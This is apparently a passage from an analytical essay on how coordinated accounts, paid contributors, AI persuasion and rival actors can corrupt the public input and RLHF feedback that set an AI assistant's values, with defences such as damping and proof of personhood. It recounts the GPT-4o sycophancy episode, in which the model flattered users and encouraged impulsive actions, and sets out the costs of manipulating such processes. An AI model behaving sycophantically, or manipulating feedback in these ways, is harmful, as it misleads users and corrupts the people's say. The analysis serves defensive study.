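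A group that marks harmless videos makes the filter stricter for everyone. In simulations with data from Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform, about 40 coordinated users, or 1% of those used to set the filter, reduced the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20%. Honest users mark videos so rarely that a small group can supply most of the signal, as in the invented-animal experiment.

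The 20% is a worst case because it assumes that the group can see the platform's hidden risk scores. Without them, the group can mark popular videos and hope that these are also low-risk. When 0.2% of users marked a tenth of what they saw, this approach reduced quality by about 2%, compared with 10% when the group could see the scores. The group also could not choose which kind of video lost out. An older study, *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, likewise found that vulnerability depends heavily on design, and that systems that copy the choices of similar users are especially easy to manipulate.

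De Toni and colleagues largely solved the problem by giving each user a separate filter. Like Christiano's protocol, this works only for behaviour that can differ between users.

### Voting when extra identities are free

The 100 voters and 40 users in these examples could also be one person with many accounts. When extra identities are free to create, even the best voting rule is nearly useless.

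In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considered rules that treat all options alike and under which nobody ever gains by casting extra votes or by staying away. He proved that with two options, the most responsive such rule picks an option if every vote supports it and otherwise flips a coin. It flips a coin even if 999,999 people want a strict assistant and one wants a lenient one. With more than two options, the rule first draws two at random and then does the same.

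Voting rules can work much better if each extra identity has a cost. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), Liad Wagman and Conitzer found the most responsive false-name-proof rule for two options and proved that its chance of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

As a simplified example, suppose winning is worth $100 to each voter and an extra identity costs $1. If each vote of lead raises an option's chance of winning by one percentage point, an extra vote brings its owner at most $1 of expected benefit, so buying one is never profitable. Under this rule, a lead of 50 votes guarantees a win, and large electorates usually produce a lead at least that big.

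The rule is vulnerable because supporters can share the cost of extra votes. If 5,500 people want one option and 4,500 the other, one extra vote for the majority costs $1 but brings its supporters a combined benefit of $5,500. To deter this, the rule must make each vote's effect thousands of times smaller. The majority's chance of winning then rises only from 50% to about 50.2%. Wagman and Conitzer found more generally that a rule able to withstand such cost-sharing chooses the majority's favourite with relatively low probability, even in a large electorate.

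A single actor with a lot to gain creates a similar problem. If the result is worth $1 million to someone and an identity costs $0.26, the rule for individuals can simply follow the majority only when the majority leads by about 1.9 million votes. The required lead grows with the actor's stake, which may rise as the AI becomes more powerful.

### What a false identity costs now

The $0.26 figure is the average price of getting a new account through text-message verification in the United States over the year to July 2025. The average was $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. These prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025 to track the market for fake accounts. They are a lower limit on the cost of a convincing account, which costs more to run than to open.

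If 1,000 honest contributors to an open consultation average 40 on the refusal scale, an actor who adds 200 accounts and enters 100 from each raises the average to 50. At the American price, verifying the 200 accounts costs $52.

Many developers recruit through survey companies instead of open sign-ups, but those panels are now vulnerable to false identities too. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey respondent that kept up a consistent invented personality, and reported in November 2025 that it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Each completed survey cost about five cents. He calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have reversed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So few were enough because the polls were close, as with the near-tied leaderboard. His study doesn't measure how many respondents in real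 surveys are AI systems.

AI also reduces the work of making accounts look independent. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026) that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, vary their wording and coordinate with each other. The paper forecasts this risk but does not measure it. Such personas would weaken the common defence of looking for accounts that post the same text at the same time.

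The Influence Limiter works against false identities only where a later check can show whose ratings were right. Otherwise, a developer has to make identities harder to obtain.

### Proof of personhood

A *proof-of-personhood* scheme tries to give each living person exactly one credential. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a trusted issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have one without revealing who they are, and the website can tell if the same credential is used twice. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, issues a similar credential to people who let a device scan their irises.

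A working scheme would stop the $52 attack, because an actor who wants 200 votes would need 200 people and would have to pay each of them enough to hand over a credential. It would not stop those people from selling their credentials or letting an AI system answer in their name. False identities would cost about as much as paid contributors, which is a large improvement when accounts cost 26 cents, but perhaps a small one where a day's wage is a few dollars.

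Schemes based on documents also exclude the roughly 800 million people who, by the World Bank's estimate, have no official proof of identity. Iris scans avoid that problem, but people must visit a device and be willing to give a company their biometric data. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting such data, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete what it had gathered in Kenya.

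Excluding people biases the result if their views differ from everyone else's. For example, if 10% of the public can't or won't get a credential and their views average 70, while everyone else's average 40, the true average is 43 but the measured one is 40. Whether a scheme is worth using therefore depends on whether it excludes fewer people than an attacker would invent.

A developer who only needs a sample could instead choose people from a population register and invite them by post. That prevents an attacker from adding contributors but not from influencing the people who accept, and registers have gaps too.

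### Persuading contributors

An actor who changes contributors' minds needs no false identities, and no check on honesty will find anything wrong, because their reports are sincere.

AI has made persuading people much easier. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those after a neutral chat.

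| Persuader | Average shift towards the position |
|---|---|
| AI systems | about 13 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had helped choose the topics and could win bonuses up to £1,000. Even after the researchers coached them on how the AI had beaten them, they fell about four points short of it.

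The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

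In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is some evidence that AI persuasion can change what people do with their own money, as well as the ratings they give on a scale.

If a similar shift applied to the refusal scale, an actor who reached a tenth of the contributors would move the average by 1.3 points, and one who reached everyone would move it by 13. A cap wouldn't prevent this, because nobody's answer needs to be extreme.

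The effect would probably be smaller in practice. The participants were paid and talked for about 14 minutes, which few people would do with an unknown chatbot. A rival actor could also argue the other side. The effects faded too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in those who replied, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. But a consultation that asked people a week after the conversation might record much of the original effect, and the resulting rule could stay in force long after they had returned to their earlier views.

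A developer may also influence the people it consults. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the most persuasive systems can decide which positions those systems argue for. If a company asks its own users how its assistant should behave, some of them may talk to that assistant every day, and those conversations may have influenced their views.

### Paying contributors

Paying contributors is easier to object to than persuading them, but not much easier to detect. De Toni and colleagues cite older research in which hiring 100 real people to interact with a social media profile cost between $0.80 and $3.00. Buying a misreport in a long consultation would presumably cost more, because clicking on a profile takes seconds and few people mind doing it.

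The secret ballot makes vote-buying harder because buyers can't verify how someone voted. A developer could copy this by never showing contributors a record of their answers and by letting them change those answers privately until the deadline, so a screenshot would prove very little. This works less well against an employer or family member who can watch the whole process. It also makes it harder for honest contributors to check that the developer counted their answers.

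### Collusion or community

Caps on individuals don't restrain groups, so a developer might cap groups directly. It could, for example, look for contributors whose answers are unusually similar and limit their combined weight. To do this fairly, the developer has to know whether the similarity comes from collusion or from a shared faith, illness or profession.

If 900 contributors give answers averaging 40 and another 100 give nearly identical answers of 90, counting everyone equally gives an average of 45. Capping the 100 at the combined weight of ten people lowers it to 40.5. If one person controls all 100 accounts, the result should be about 40, and leaving out the cap lets that person move it by five points at the expense of the other 900 contributors. If the accounts belong to 100 real people, the result should be 45, and the cap shifts it by about 4.5 points against them by removing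 the weight of 90 people.

Knowing exactly what people did may not show whether they were manipulating the system. De Toni and colleagues note that users who sincerely press "Not Interested" often could have much the same effect on everyone's filter as an organised attack. *Can Users Fix Algorithms* (2025) describes people misreporting for a good cause. In a simulation of young-adult book recommendations, most fans of the popular titles added niche books to their shelves to help readers with rarer tastes, whose recommendations then improved significantly. A filter for coordinated misreporting would have blocked these additions, correctly under the definition used here.

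Searching for similar answers may also flag the wrong people. A patients' association that emails its members a suggested reply will produce a hundred nearly identical answers. An AI-run swarm of fake accounts can easily vary its wording and a few of its opinions, and so look less coordinated than the patients.

Spot checks would help detect false identities. A developer could ask ten of the 100 similar contributors, chosen at random, to join a short video call. If half the accounts were false and their owner couldn't fake a call, the chance that all ten would pass would be less than one in a thousand. But paid contributors would pass easily, and some honest contributors would refuse the call and lose their say. People with a stigmatised illness or an uncertain immigration status, for example, have good reasons not to show their faces to a technology company.

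## Slowing down updates

A developer who can't tell a patients' association from a swarm of fake accounts can still wait and see which of them keeps giving the same answers. *Damping* means letting the AI's values move only part of the way towards new input at each update, or only after a delay. The simplest version is:

new value = old value + a × (latest input − old value)

If a is 1, the AI follows the latest input completely, and if a is 0, it never moves.

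Suppose the refusal setting is 40, honest answers also average 40, and a campaign raises the average to 60 for one round. The setting closes half of the 20-point gap if a = 0.5, rising to 50, but only a tenth of it if a = 0.1, rising to 42.

If the public sincerely changes its mind and the average stays at 60, then with a = 0.5 the setting moves to 50, 55, 57.5 and 58.75, covering more than 90% of the distance in 4 rounds. The share of the distance left after n rounds is (1 − a)^n, so with a = 0.1 it takes 22 rounds to cover more than 90%.

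| | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect of a one-round campaign | 20 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| The same campaign's effect, added up over all rounds | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rounds to cover 90% of a lasting change | 1 | 4 | 22 |
| Eventual effect of a campaign that never stops | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |

A campaign that never stops eventually has the same effect at any update speed, because the rule responds to it as it would to a lasting change of opinion. Damping also slows the setting's return to normal after a one-round campaign (second row). With a = 0.1, the setting is 2 points above normal in the first round, 1.8 in the next, then 1.62, and so on, for a total of 20. Someone who cares equally about every point in every round therefore gains as much from a one-round campaign as they would without damping. Damping does reduce the gain for someone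 who needs a large shift at one moment, such as the week before an election.

Slowing down updates also weakens influences that fade, as the effect of AI persuasion did in the experiments described earlier. Suppose an AI persuades every contributor by 13 points at once, the effect halves every three months, and the developer updates monthly. An undamped setting would move by 13 points. With a = 0.5 it would move by at most 8.4, and with a = 0.1 by at most 3.4.

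### Longer campaigns and the chance of detection

To reach 90% of its full effect, a campaign must last 4 rounds if a is 0.5 and 22 rounds if a is 0.1. If each round carries a 10% chance of detection, the chance of going undetected throughout is about 66% in the first case (0.9⁴) and about 10% in the second (0.9²²).

This assumes that each round is equally risky, but a slower campaign may also be harder to notice. If the developer looks for sudden changes in the assistant's behaviour, damping makes those changes smaller. Suppose this lowers the chance of detection from 10% a round to 2%. A 22-round campaign then goes undetected about 64% of the time, and damping loses nearly all its advantage. To keep that advantage, the developer has to monitor the incoming answers, where damping doesn't shrink the campaign.

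The extra cost to the attacker also depends on the method. Paying people for 22 rounds costs five and a half times as much as paying them for 4. But an attacker who has bought 200 accounts for $52 can use them in every round at little extra cost, unless the developer invites a new sample each time.

Damping can give people a reason to exaggerate even under the median, which otherwise removes that reason. Suppose the setting is 40, a is 0.1, and one contributor wants 50. The other answers let this person put the median anywhere from 45 to 60. Writing 50 moves the setting to 41, while writing 60 moves it to 42, which is closer to what they want. A developer could avoid this by asking only whether the setting should go up or down, then moving it by a fixed step in the direction the majority prefers.

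### The penalty for leaving the reference model

RLHF usually already damps updates with a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities for possible answers differ. The penalty's effect over many rounds of training depends on what the developer uses as the reference.

In the first section's example, a weak training push shifted an even split between two answers to about 52 to 48. If the developer always uses the original chatbot as the reference, further rounds with the same feedback leave the split there, so the fixed reference permanently limits how far the chatbot can move.

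In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), each round after the first instead uses the previous round's model as its reference. In the same idealised formula, each round then multiplies the odds by the same factor. After 20 weak rounds the split is 88 to 12, the same as after one round with a push 20 times as strong, and further rounds move it closer to certainty. Under the damping rule, the setting at least stops moving when it reaches the input.

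The reference can also trail behind the model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) tests a "soft" update, which moves the reference slightly towards the current model at every step, and a "hard" update, which replaces the reference with the current model after a set number of steps. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) updates the reference's parameters by the damping rule, with a equal to 1 − η in the paper's notation. Together with a new way of estimating the penalty, this raised a small model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%.

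The usual reason to move the reference is to improve performance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that with a fixed reference, the penalty grows as the model improves and eventually prevents further improvement. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference worked better than keeping it fixed and gradually weakening the penalty. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar choice elsewhere in reinforcement learning as a trade-off between stability and recency.

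The penalty does not fix a corrupted reward model, which is its main weakness as a defence against manipulation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge" because it only limits how far the model moves towards a wrong target. The paper also cites recent training of reasoning models that dropped the penalty altogether.

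### Batches, waiting periods and repeated votes

Developers can also update periodically instead of continuously. This dilutes a short campaign only if the developer averages the input from the whole period. Suppose a company retrains every ten weeks. If it uses all ten weeks of ratings, a one-week campaign gets about a tenth of the weight. If it uses only the last week's ratings, an attacker who knows which week that is can run the campaign then and avoid any dilution.

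A *waiting period* delays when a decision takes effect. It doesn't make the change smaller, so it helps only if somebody uses the time to check the input and has the power to stop the change.

Repeated votes work well against short campaigns but badly against persistent ones. In an earlier example, 100 organised voters joined 9,900 who chose by coin flip and raised the chance of a strict result from 50% to 84%. If the developer adopts the strict setting only after it wins three separate votes, with new coin flips each time, the chance is 12.5% without the group, about 21% if the group takes part in one vote, and about 59% if it takes part in all three. A group that persists through all three votes therefore adds 47 percentage points to the chance of a strict result, compared with 34 in a single vote.

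A supermajority rule delays change until support is broad, so the developer may wait a long time while opinion moves from 50% to 67%. A small group can still decide the result when support is just below the threshold, as in the earlier example of a 67-vote threshold.

### How the loss grows with corruption

Computer scientists have studied how well a system can learn when someone tampers with part of its feedback. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, such as which advertisement to show, and receives a noisy reward for the one it chose. The learner's *regret* is how much less reward it collects than if it had always chosen the best option.

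*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies stochastic bandit problems in which an adversary can alter the rewards. The total corruption, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest alteration in each round. Standard methods do badly because they rely on a few early observations, and an adversary who corrupts those can make the method permanently discard the best option.

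Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose one option is always worth 1 and the other 0, but the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. Any learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average, or 50 if C is 100. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that any method that performs close to optimally on clean data must, in some cases, lose an amount proportional to C.

The paper's own method doesn't require knowing C in advance, and its loss grows in proportion to C. It runs several copies of a standard method at different speeds. The fastest copy handles at least half of the rounds, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. A copy that handles one round in 64 receives on average a 64th of the corruption, so it learns slowly but is hard to corrupt. When a slow copy rules out an option, all the faster copies must drop it too.

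A follow-up, *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), reduced the damage by adding the loss from corruption to the ordinary loss instead of multiplying the two. Later work extended such guarantees to comparisons of the kind that RLHF uses. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, allow an adversary to flip C labels out of T. Their method gives less weight to comparisons on which the learner has little other information. Without constants and logarithms, its regret is

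d√T + dC

where d is the number of features that determine an answer's value. They prove that no method can do much better. The flipped labels become the larger source of loss once C exceeds √T, which is 100 labels in 10,000 but only 1,000 in a million. The share of dishonest labels that it takes to outweigh ordinary noise therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, from 1% to 0.1%.

Corrupted feedback does more damage when the developer cares most about rare bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a system that judges a policy by its average result in the worst fraction α of cases. In their bound, the loss from flipped labels grows as 1/α, while the ordinary loss grows only as 1/√α. For a developer concerned with the worst 5% of cases, these factors are 20 and about 4.5.

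Collecting feedback from more sources helps only with noise. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers M sources, each of which may deviate from the ideal feedback by a total of ω over K rounds. The paper's method has regret of about √(K/M) + ω. With 10,000 rounds, 100 sources and ω = 50, that is 10 + 50, and adding sources would reduce only the 10. If the developer instead pools the labels as if they were all unbiased, regret can be as large as ω√K, which is 5,000 here. These figures again leave out constants.

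All these guarantees assume a limit on the total amount of corruption, C. If a campaign flips 1% of the labels forever, C grows with T, so the damage per round never disappears, which is also true with damping. The guarantees also assume a single right answer to learn. Shi and colleagues count any lasting difference from the ideal as imperfection, so they would count a sincere minority's disagreement as error. The same is true of *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) if some of the feedback it treats as corrupt is honest disagreement.

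### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A process that responds quickly can also go wrong when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

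The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

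Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

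Slower updates alone would probably not have prevented this. The ratings were sincere, and if people keep preferring flattery in the moment, slow updates eventually make the model as flattering as fast ones would. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". More time would have helped if OpenAI had used it to measure something different, such as what users thought of the model after several weeks.

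Smaller steps might even have made the problem harder to see. People noticed this update quickly because the change was large, and OpenAI could undo it because it still had the old model. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good, and it also planned an optional early testing phase. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, which is a reason to let some behaviour vary between users.

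### The Beanstalk vote of April 2022

Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project whose token holders could vote to change its code and move its funds. Halborn, a blockchain security company, explains that an emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority skip the standard process and carry out a proposal after 24 hours.

According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the attacker first deposited enough tokens to submit a malicious proposal, then waited out the 24-hour delay. On 17 April 2022, the attacker took out a *flash loan*, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction, and used it to obtain a two-thirds majority. The proposal passed and transferred the project's assets. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

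The attacker who targeted Beanstalk borrowed more than a billion dollars, according to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, and the voting power this bought existed for a single transaction. Beanstalk's code worked as written and required both a supermajority and a waiting period, but the waiting period ran before the attacker had the votes, so nobody had time to react afterward.

Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Omniscia, which had audited the project, blamed the hijack on a vulnerability to flash loans and said that the code in use differed from the code it had checked. The developers disputed Omniscia's account.

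Beanstalk measured voting power at the moment of the vote. Counting votes from a checkpoint fixed before the proposal appeared would have excluded the borrowed tokens. Averaging each holder's balance over the previous week would have worked almost as well, because a billion dollars held for 15 seconds would have counted as about $25,000. A delay between the vote and the transfer would have given other holders time to object or withdraw their money, but it would not have cancelled the borrowed votes.

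In a consultation on an AI's values, the equivalent of a flash loan is renting a large set of accounts for a day. A developer could count only accounts that existed before it announced the topic, or average each account's answers over several months. Patient attackers would still succeed, but they would have to keep their accounts running for much longer.

### Entrenching the starting values

Every form of damping favours whoever chose the starting values. Suppose a developer starts the refusal setting at 20 when the public wants 60. With a = 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the setting is still below 34 after four updates. Closing 90% of the gap takes 22 updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and at that pace 22 updates would take more than four years.

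The loss from a bad start adds up over the rounds. If each point of error in each round counts as one unit of loss, a start 40 points too low leads to a total loss of 40/a units, which is 80 units with a = 0.5 and 400 with a = 0.1. The loss is the same whether the developer made an honest mistake or somebody captured the process before it began.

A one-round campaign has the same total effect at any speed, as the table showed, but reducing a from 0.5 to 0.1 makes control of the starting point five times as valuable. An actor who cares about the long run then has more reason to try to influence the people who set the initial values and rules than to influence the contributors.

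The RLHF penalty for moving away from a reference model raises the same problem. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) notes that this penalty can prevent a model from reaching the best policy, because the reference point is fixed. But removing every constraint often leads to incoherent output, so a developer can't simply drop the penalty to give the public more say. Supermajority requirements can entrench a setting even more firmly. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, 34 people can keep a setting that everyone else wants to replace.

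One possible remedy is to update quickly at first and more slowly later. If a is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, the setting is the plain average of all the rounds so far, and the developer's starting value has no weight after the first round. But this gives early contributors the advantage instead. After 20 rounds, the setting would need another 180 rounds to cover 90% of a lasting change. An attacker who dominated the first round would also control the setting completely until the second.

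Damping also delays the correction of mistakes. If an assistant gives dangerous advice about a drug, 22 rounds is far too long to wait for a fix. A developer can correct factual errors outside the pooled input process because it can check them against evidence. Mistakes about values are harder to correct this way when the main evidence comes from the people they harm.

### Small changes first

A natural reply to these objections is that small, reversible changes could be made faster than large ones. The method of Lykouris and colleagues has a similar structure. Its fast copies make most of the choices, but the slow copies can overrule them.

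Suppose the developer keeps a slow baseline that follows the damping rule with a = 0.1. The actual setting follows the latest input immediately, but must stay within 5 points of the baseline. Both start at 40, and the public then moves to 70 and stays there. In the first round, the baseline rises to 43 and the setting to 48. The setting covers 90% of the distance to 70 in 13 rounds, compared with 22 under the damping rule alone.

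This arrangement also does better against short campaigns, because reversing quickly matters more here than moving slowly. If a campaign pushes the input to 70 for one round and then stops, the setting rises by 8 points and returns to 40 in the next round. Under the damping rule alone, it would rise by only 3 points but return so slowly that the effect would add up to 30 points over all rounds.

The limit has to apply to the total distance from the baseline. If the developer limited only the size of each step, an attacker could split a 40-point change into twenty harmless-looking steps of 2 points. A campaign that never stops would still succeed eventually, and sooner than under slow damping. An attacker who needs only 5 points could also get them almost at once.

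Somebody also has to decide which changes are small and reversible, which can be hard to judge in advance. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Restoring the old model took a day, but couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the flattering model's advice. When an AI can move money or take other irreversible actions, as the Beanstalk code could, even a brief change in its values may do permanent harm.

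## How the incentive grows as the AI gains power

An AI that can move money or take other irreversible actions is worth more to anyone who could change its values. An actor's *stake* is how much they would gain if the AI had exactly the values they want. This stake depends mostly on how much people delegate to the AI.

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives three reasons why an AI's goals matter more as people delegate more to it: people hand over tasks more often, the tasks involve higher stakes, and people are less able to oversee the work. The paper covers AI systems with the wrong goals in general, but all three changes also increase the incentive to manipulate an AI's values. If an assistant makes ten times as many decisions and each one matters ten times as much, the total stakes grow a hundredfold. Less oversight also makes the manipulation less likely to be noticed.

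### The break-even point

A calculation can illustrate how quickly a growing stake makes an influence cap too weak to keep manipulation from paying. Let S be one actor's stake in dollars and k the cost of each additional false or paid identity. Let c be the share of the full scale that one identity can move.

One more identity is worth S × c to the actor, so the actor gains by adding identities when S × c exceeds k. The developer must keep the cap c below k/S to deter the actor.

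By the step-by-step argument, n genuine contributors can move the AI across the whole scale only if nc is at least 1. Since c has to stay below k/S, n must be at least S/k. With identities at $10 each:

| Stake | Highest safe cap (share of the scale) | Genuine contributors needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| $1 billion | 0.000001% | 100 million |
| $100 billion | 0.00000001% | 10 billion |

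The last figure is more than the number of people alive. The $10 is an assumption, and it is far above the 26 cents that an American phone-verified account costs.

The largest stake that a process can withstand is the number of contributors times the cost of an identity. For a consultation of 1,000 people at $10 each, the limit is only $10,000. If all 8 billion people took part, the limit would be $80 billion, and identities would have to cost $125 each to withstand a stake of $1 trillion.

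A developer can reduce the number of contributors needed by making the AI less responsive. If the public can move it across only a tenth of the scale, a stake of $1 billion requires 10 million contributors instead of 100 million. As before, this trades responsiveness for security. If the number of contributors and the identity costs stay the same, the developer has to halve the AI's responsiveness each time the stake doubles.

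For a narrow topic, n is the number of people who give input on that topic. At $10 per rating, the 300 ratings on a local election in an earlier example would deter manipulation only up to a stake of about $3,000, and a candidate might well spend more than that on leaflets.

### Changing the assumptions

The calculation treats every identity as equally effective, so if one is worth buying, a million are too. In a plain average, however, each new identity moves the result less than the one before. Suppose the stake S is $1 million, each identity costs k = $10, the n honest contributors all want 0 and the actor wants 100. The actor should stop buying when the next identity would bring in less than $10, which happens when the total number of contributors, honest and bought, reaches √(n × S/k).

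| Honest contributors | Identities the actor buys | Resulting setting | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 90 | $90,000 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 50 | $250,000 |
| 90,000 | about 4,900 | about 5 | about $49,000 |
| 100,000 | none | 0 | nothing |

The damage is therefore slight when a process has just under the break-even number of contributors, but the actor almost entirely controls a process with a hundredth of that number.

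Majority voting can be far more vulnerable. If 10,000 honest voters choose by coin flip, one extra vote raises its side's chance of winning by about 0.4 percentage points. To someone with $1 million at stake, that vote is worth about $4,000. The effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of voters, so the developer would need about 1.6 billion of them to bring the value of an extra vote down to $10. If instead every level of support is equally likely, 50,000 voters are enough.

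The cost of an identity won't stay constant either. It may rise as an actor buys up the cheapest identities, since the people most willing to sell their credentials will sell first. It may also fall as AI systems get better at passing for people. Baum points out that if a process gave AI systems a say of their own, someone could mass-produce new members of society by copying software onto more hardware. An identity would then cost as much as running one more copy.

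Punishment raises the effective cost of a false identity. If each one carries a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine, its average cost rises from $10 to $110, and about 9,100 contributors are enough to make manipulation unprofitable for someone with $1 million at stake. But a fine deters only people whom a court can reach, and some of the actors with the most at stake are foreign governments.

Actors who want the same thing can also pool their money. Ten companies with $1 million each at stake have $10 million at stake together, so a cap that deters each company separately may not deter all ten acting jointly. Pooling is hard to arrange because each company would prefer that the others paid, but trade associations exist largely to overcome that problem.

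### Contests between rivals

When actors want different things, each one's spending gives the others a reason to spend. The economist Gordon Tullock described a simple model of this in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Several contestants spend money to win a prize worth V, nobody gets their money back, and each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending.

If a contestant spends x and the others spend Y altogether, that contestant's chance is x/(x + Y). One more dollar raises their expected winnings by V × Y/(x + Y)², and they stop when this falls to one dollar. With N equal contestants, each therefore spends V × (N − 1)/N², and together they spend

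V × (N − 1)/N

Two contestants each spend a quarter of the prize's value, or half of it in total. Ten each spend 9%, or 90% in total. If the AI becomes powerful enough that controlling its values is worth a thousand times as much, the contestants spend a thousand times as much.

Real political spending is usually far below what Tullock's model predicts. In their 2003 paper *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder noted that defence firms and their associations had given candidates and parties around $10 million in an election cycle, while the government was spending roughly $134 billion a year on defence procurement. One explanation is that donations buy little, because legislators have other reasons for voting as they do and a donor can't enforce a bargain. An open average lacks this protection because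 each identity moves the result by a known amount, so the model may describe a badly defended consultation better than it describes Congress.

Rivals who want opposite things may not protect everyone else, even if their efforts cancel out. Suppose 1,000 honest contributors average 50 on the refusal scale. One actor wants 100 and another wants 0, each has $1 million at stake, and each identity costs $10. If each actor responds as well as possible to the other, each buys 24,500 identities for $245,000, and the average stays at 50.

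The rivals' purchases cancel out changes in public opinion as well as each other. If the honest average rises to 60, the strict actor needs 100 fewer identities, the lenient actor buys 100 more, and the overall average is still 50. As long as both actors keep buying, the result depends only on their stakes. If the strict actor's stake were three times the lenient actor's, the setting would be 75, whatever the 1,000 people wanted.

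This result depends on both actors knowing what the public thinks and how much the other is spending. With worse information, they would offset the public less exactly. Still, an assistant's stable behaviour is poor evidence that nobody is manipulating it.

### Bargaining and detection

Both rivals would be better off if neither bought anything. They would save $490,000 between them, the setting would still be 50, and the public would get its influence back. But they buy identities in secret, and if one keeps an agreement not to buy, the other can move the setting to about 93 or 7 for roughly $61,000. Rivals are more likely to keep an agreement if they can check each other's behaviour, for example through an auditor they both trust with the raw input.

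A bargain between rivals can also hurt everyone else. For example, two companies that sell the same product might agree to make an assistant less willing to mention the product's risks.

If bargaining fails and the stakes are high enough, actors may do worse things than buy accounts. Baum imagines one country that invests in AI and another that invests in weapons. The first builds an extremely powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and the second then kills the first country's population so that the AI follows the survivors' values. Although this scenario is remote from anything a chatbot company faces, it shows that a rule that counts whoever is alive can reward killing. An attacker might also misjudge the consequences and cause a catastrophe for everyone, as governments might have done if they had started a nuclear war before scientists discovered nuclear winter.

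More capable AI may also help the defence by detecting false identities. If a detection system removes 90% of them, each one that survives costs the actor ten times as much. If it removes 99%, each costs a hundred times as much. But a process that was barely safe without detection at a stake of $1 million would need to remove 99.9% to be as safe at $1 billion. The actor can also use the same advances in AI to make better false identities, and it isn't clear which side benefits more.

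### Documented attempts since 2025

Governments and organised networks have already tried to influence what AI systems tell people. In the known cases, they mostly targeted web text and developers' rules, probably because few developers use open public input to decide anything important.

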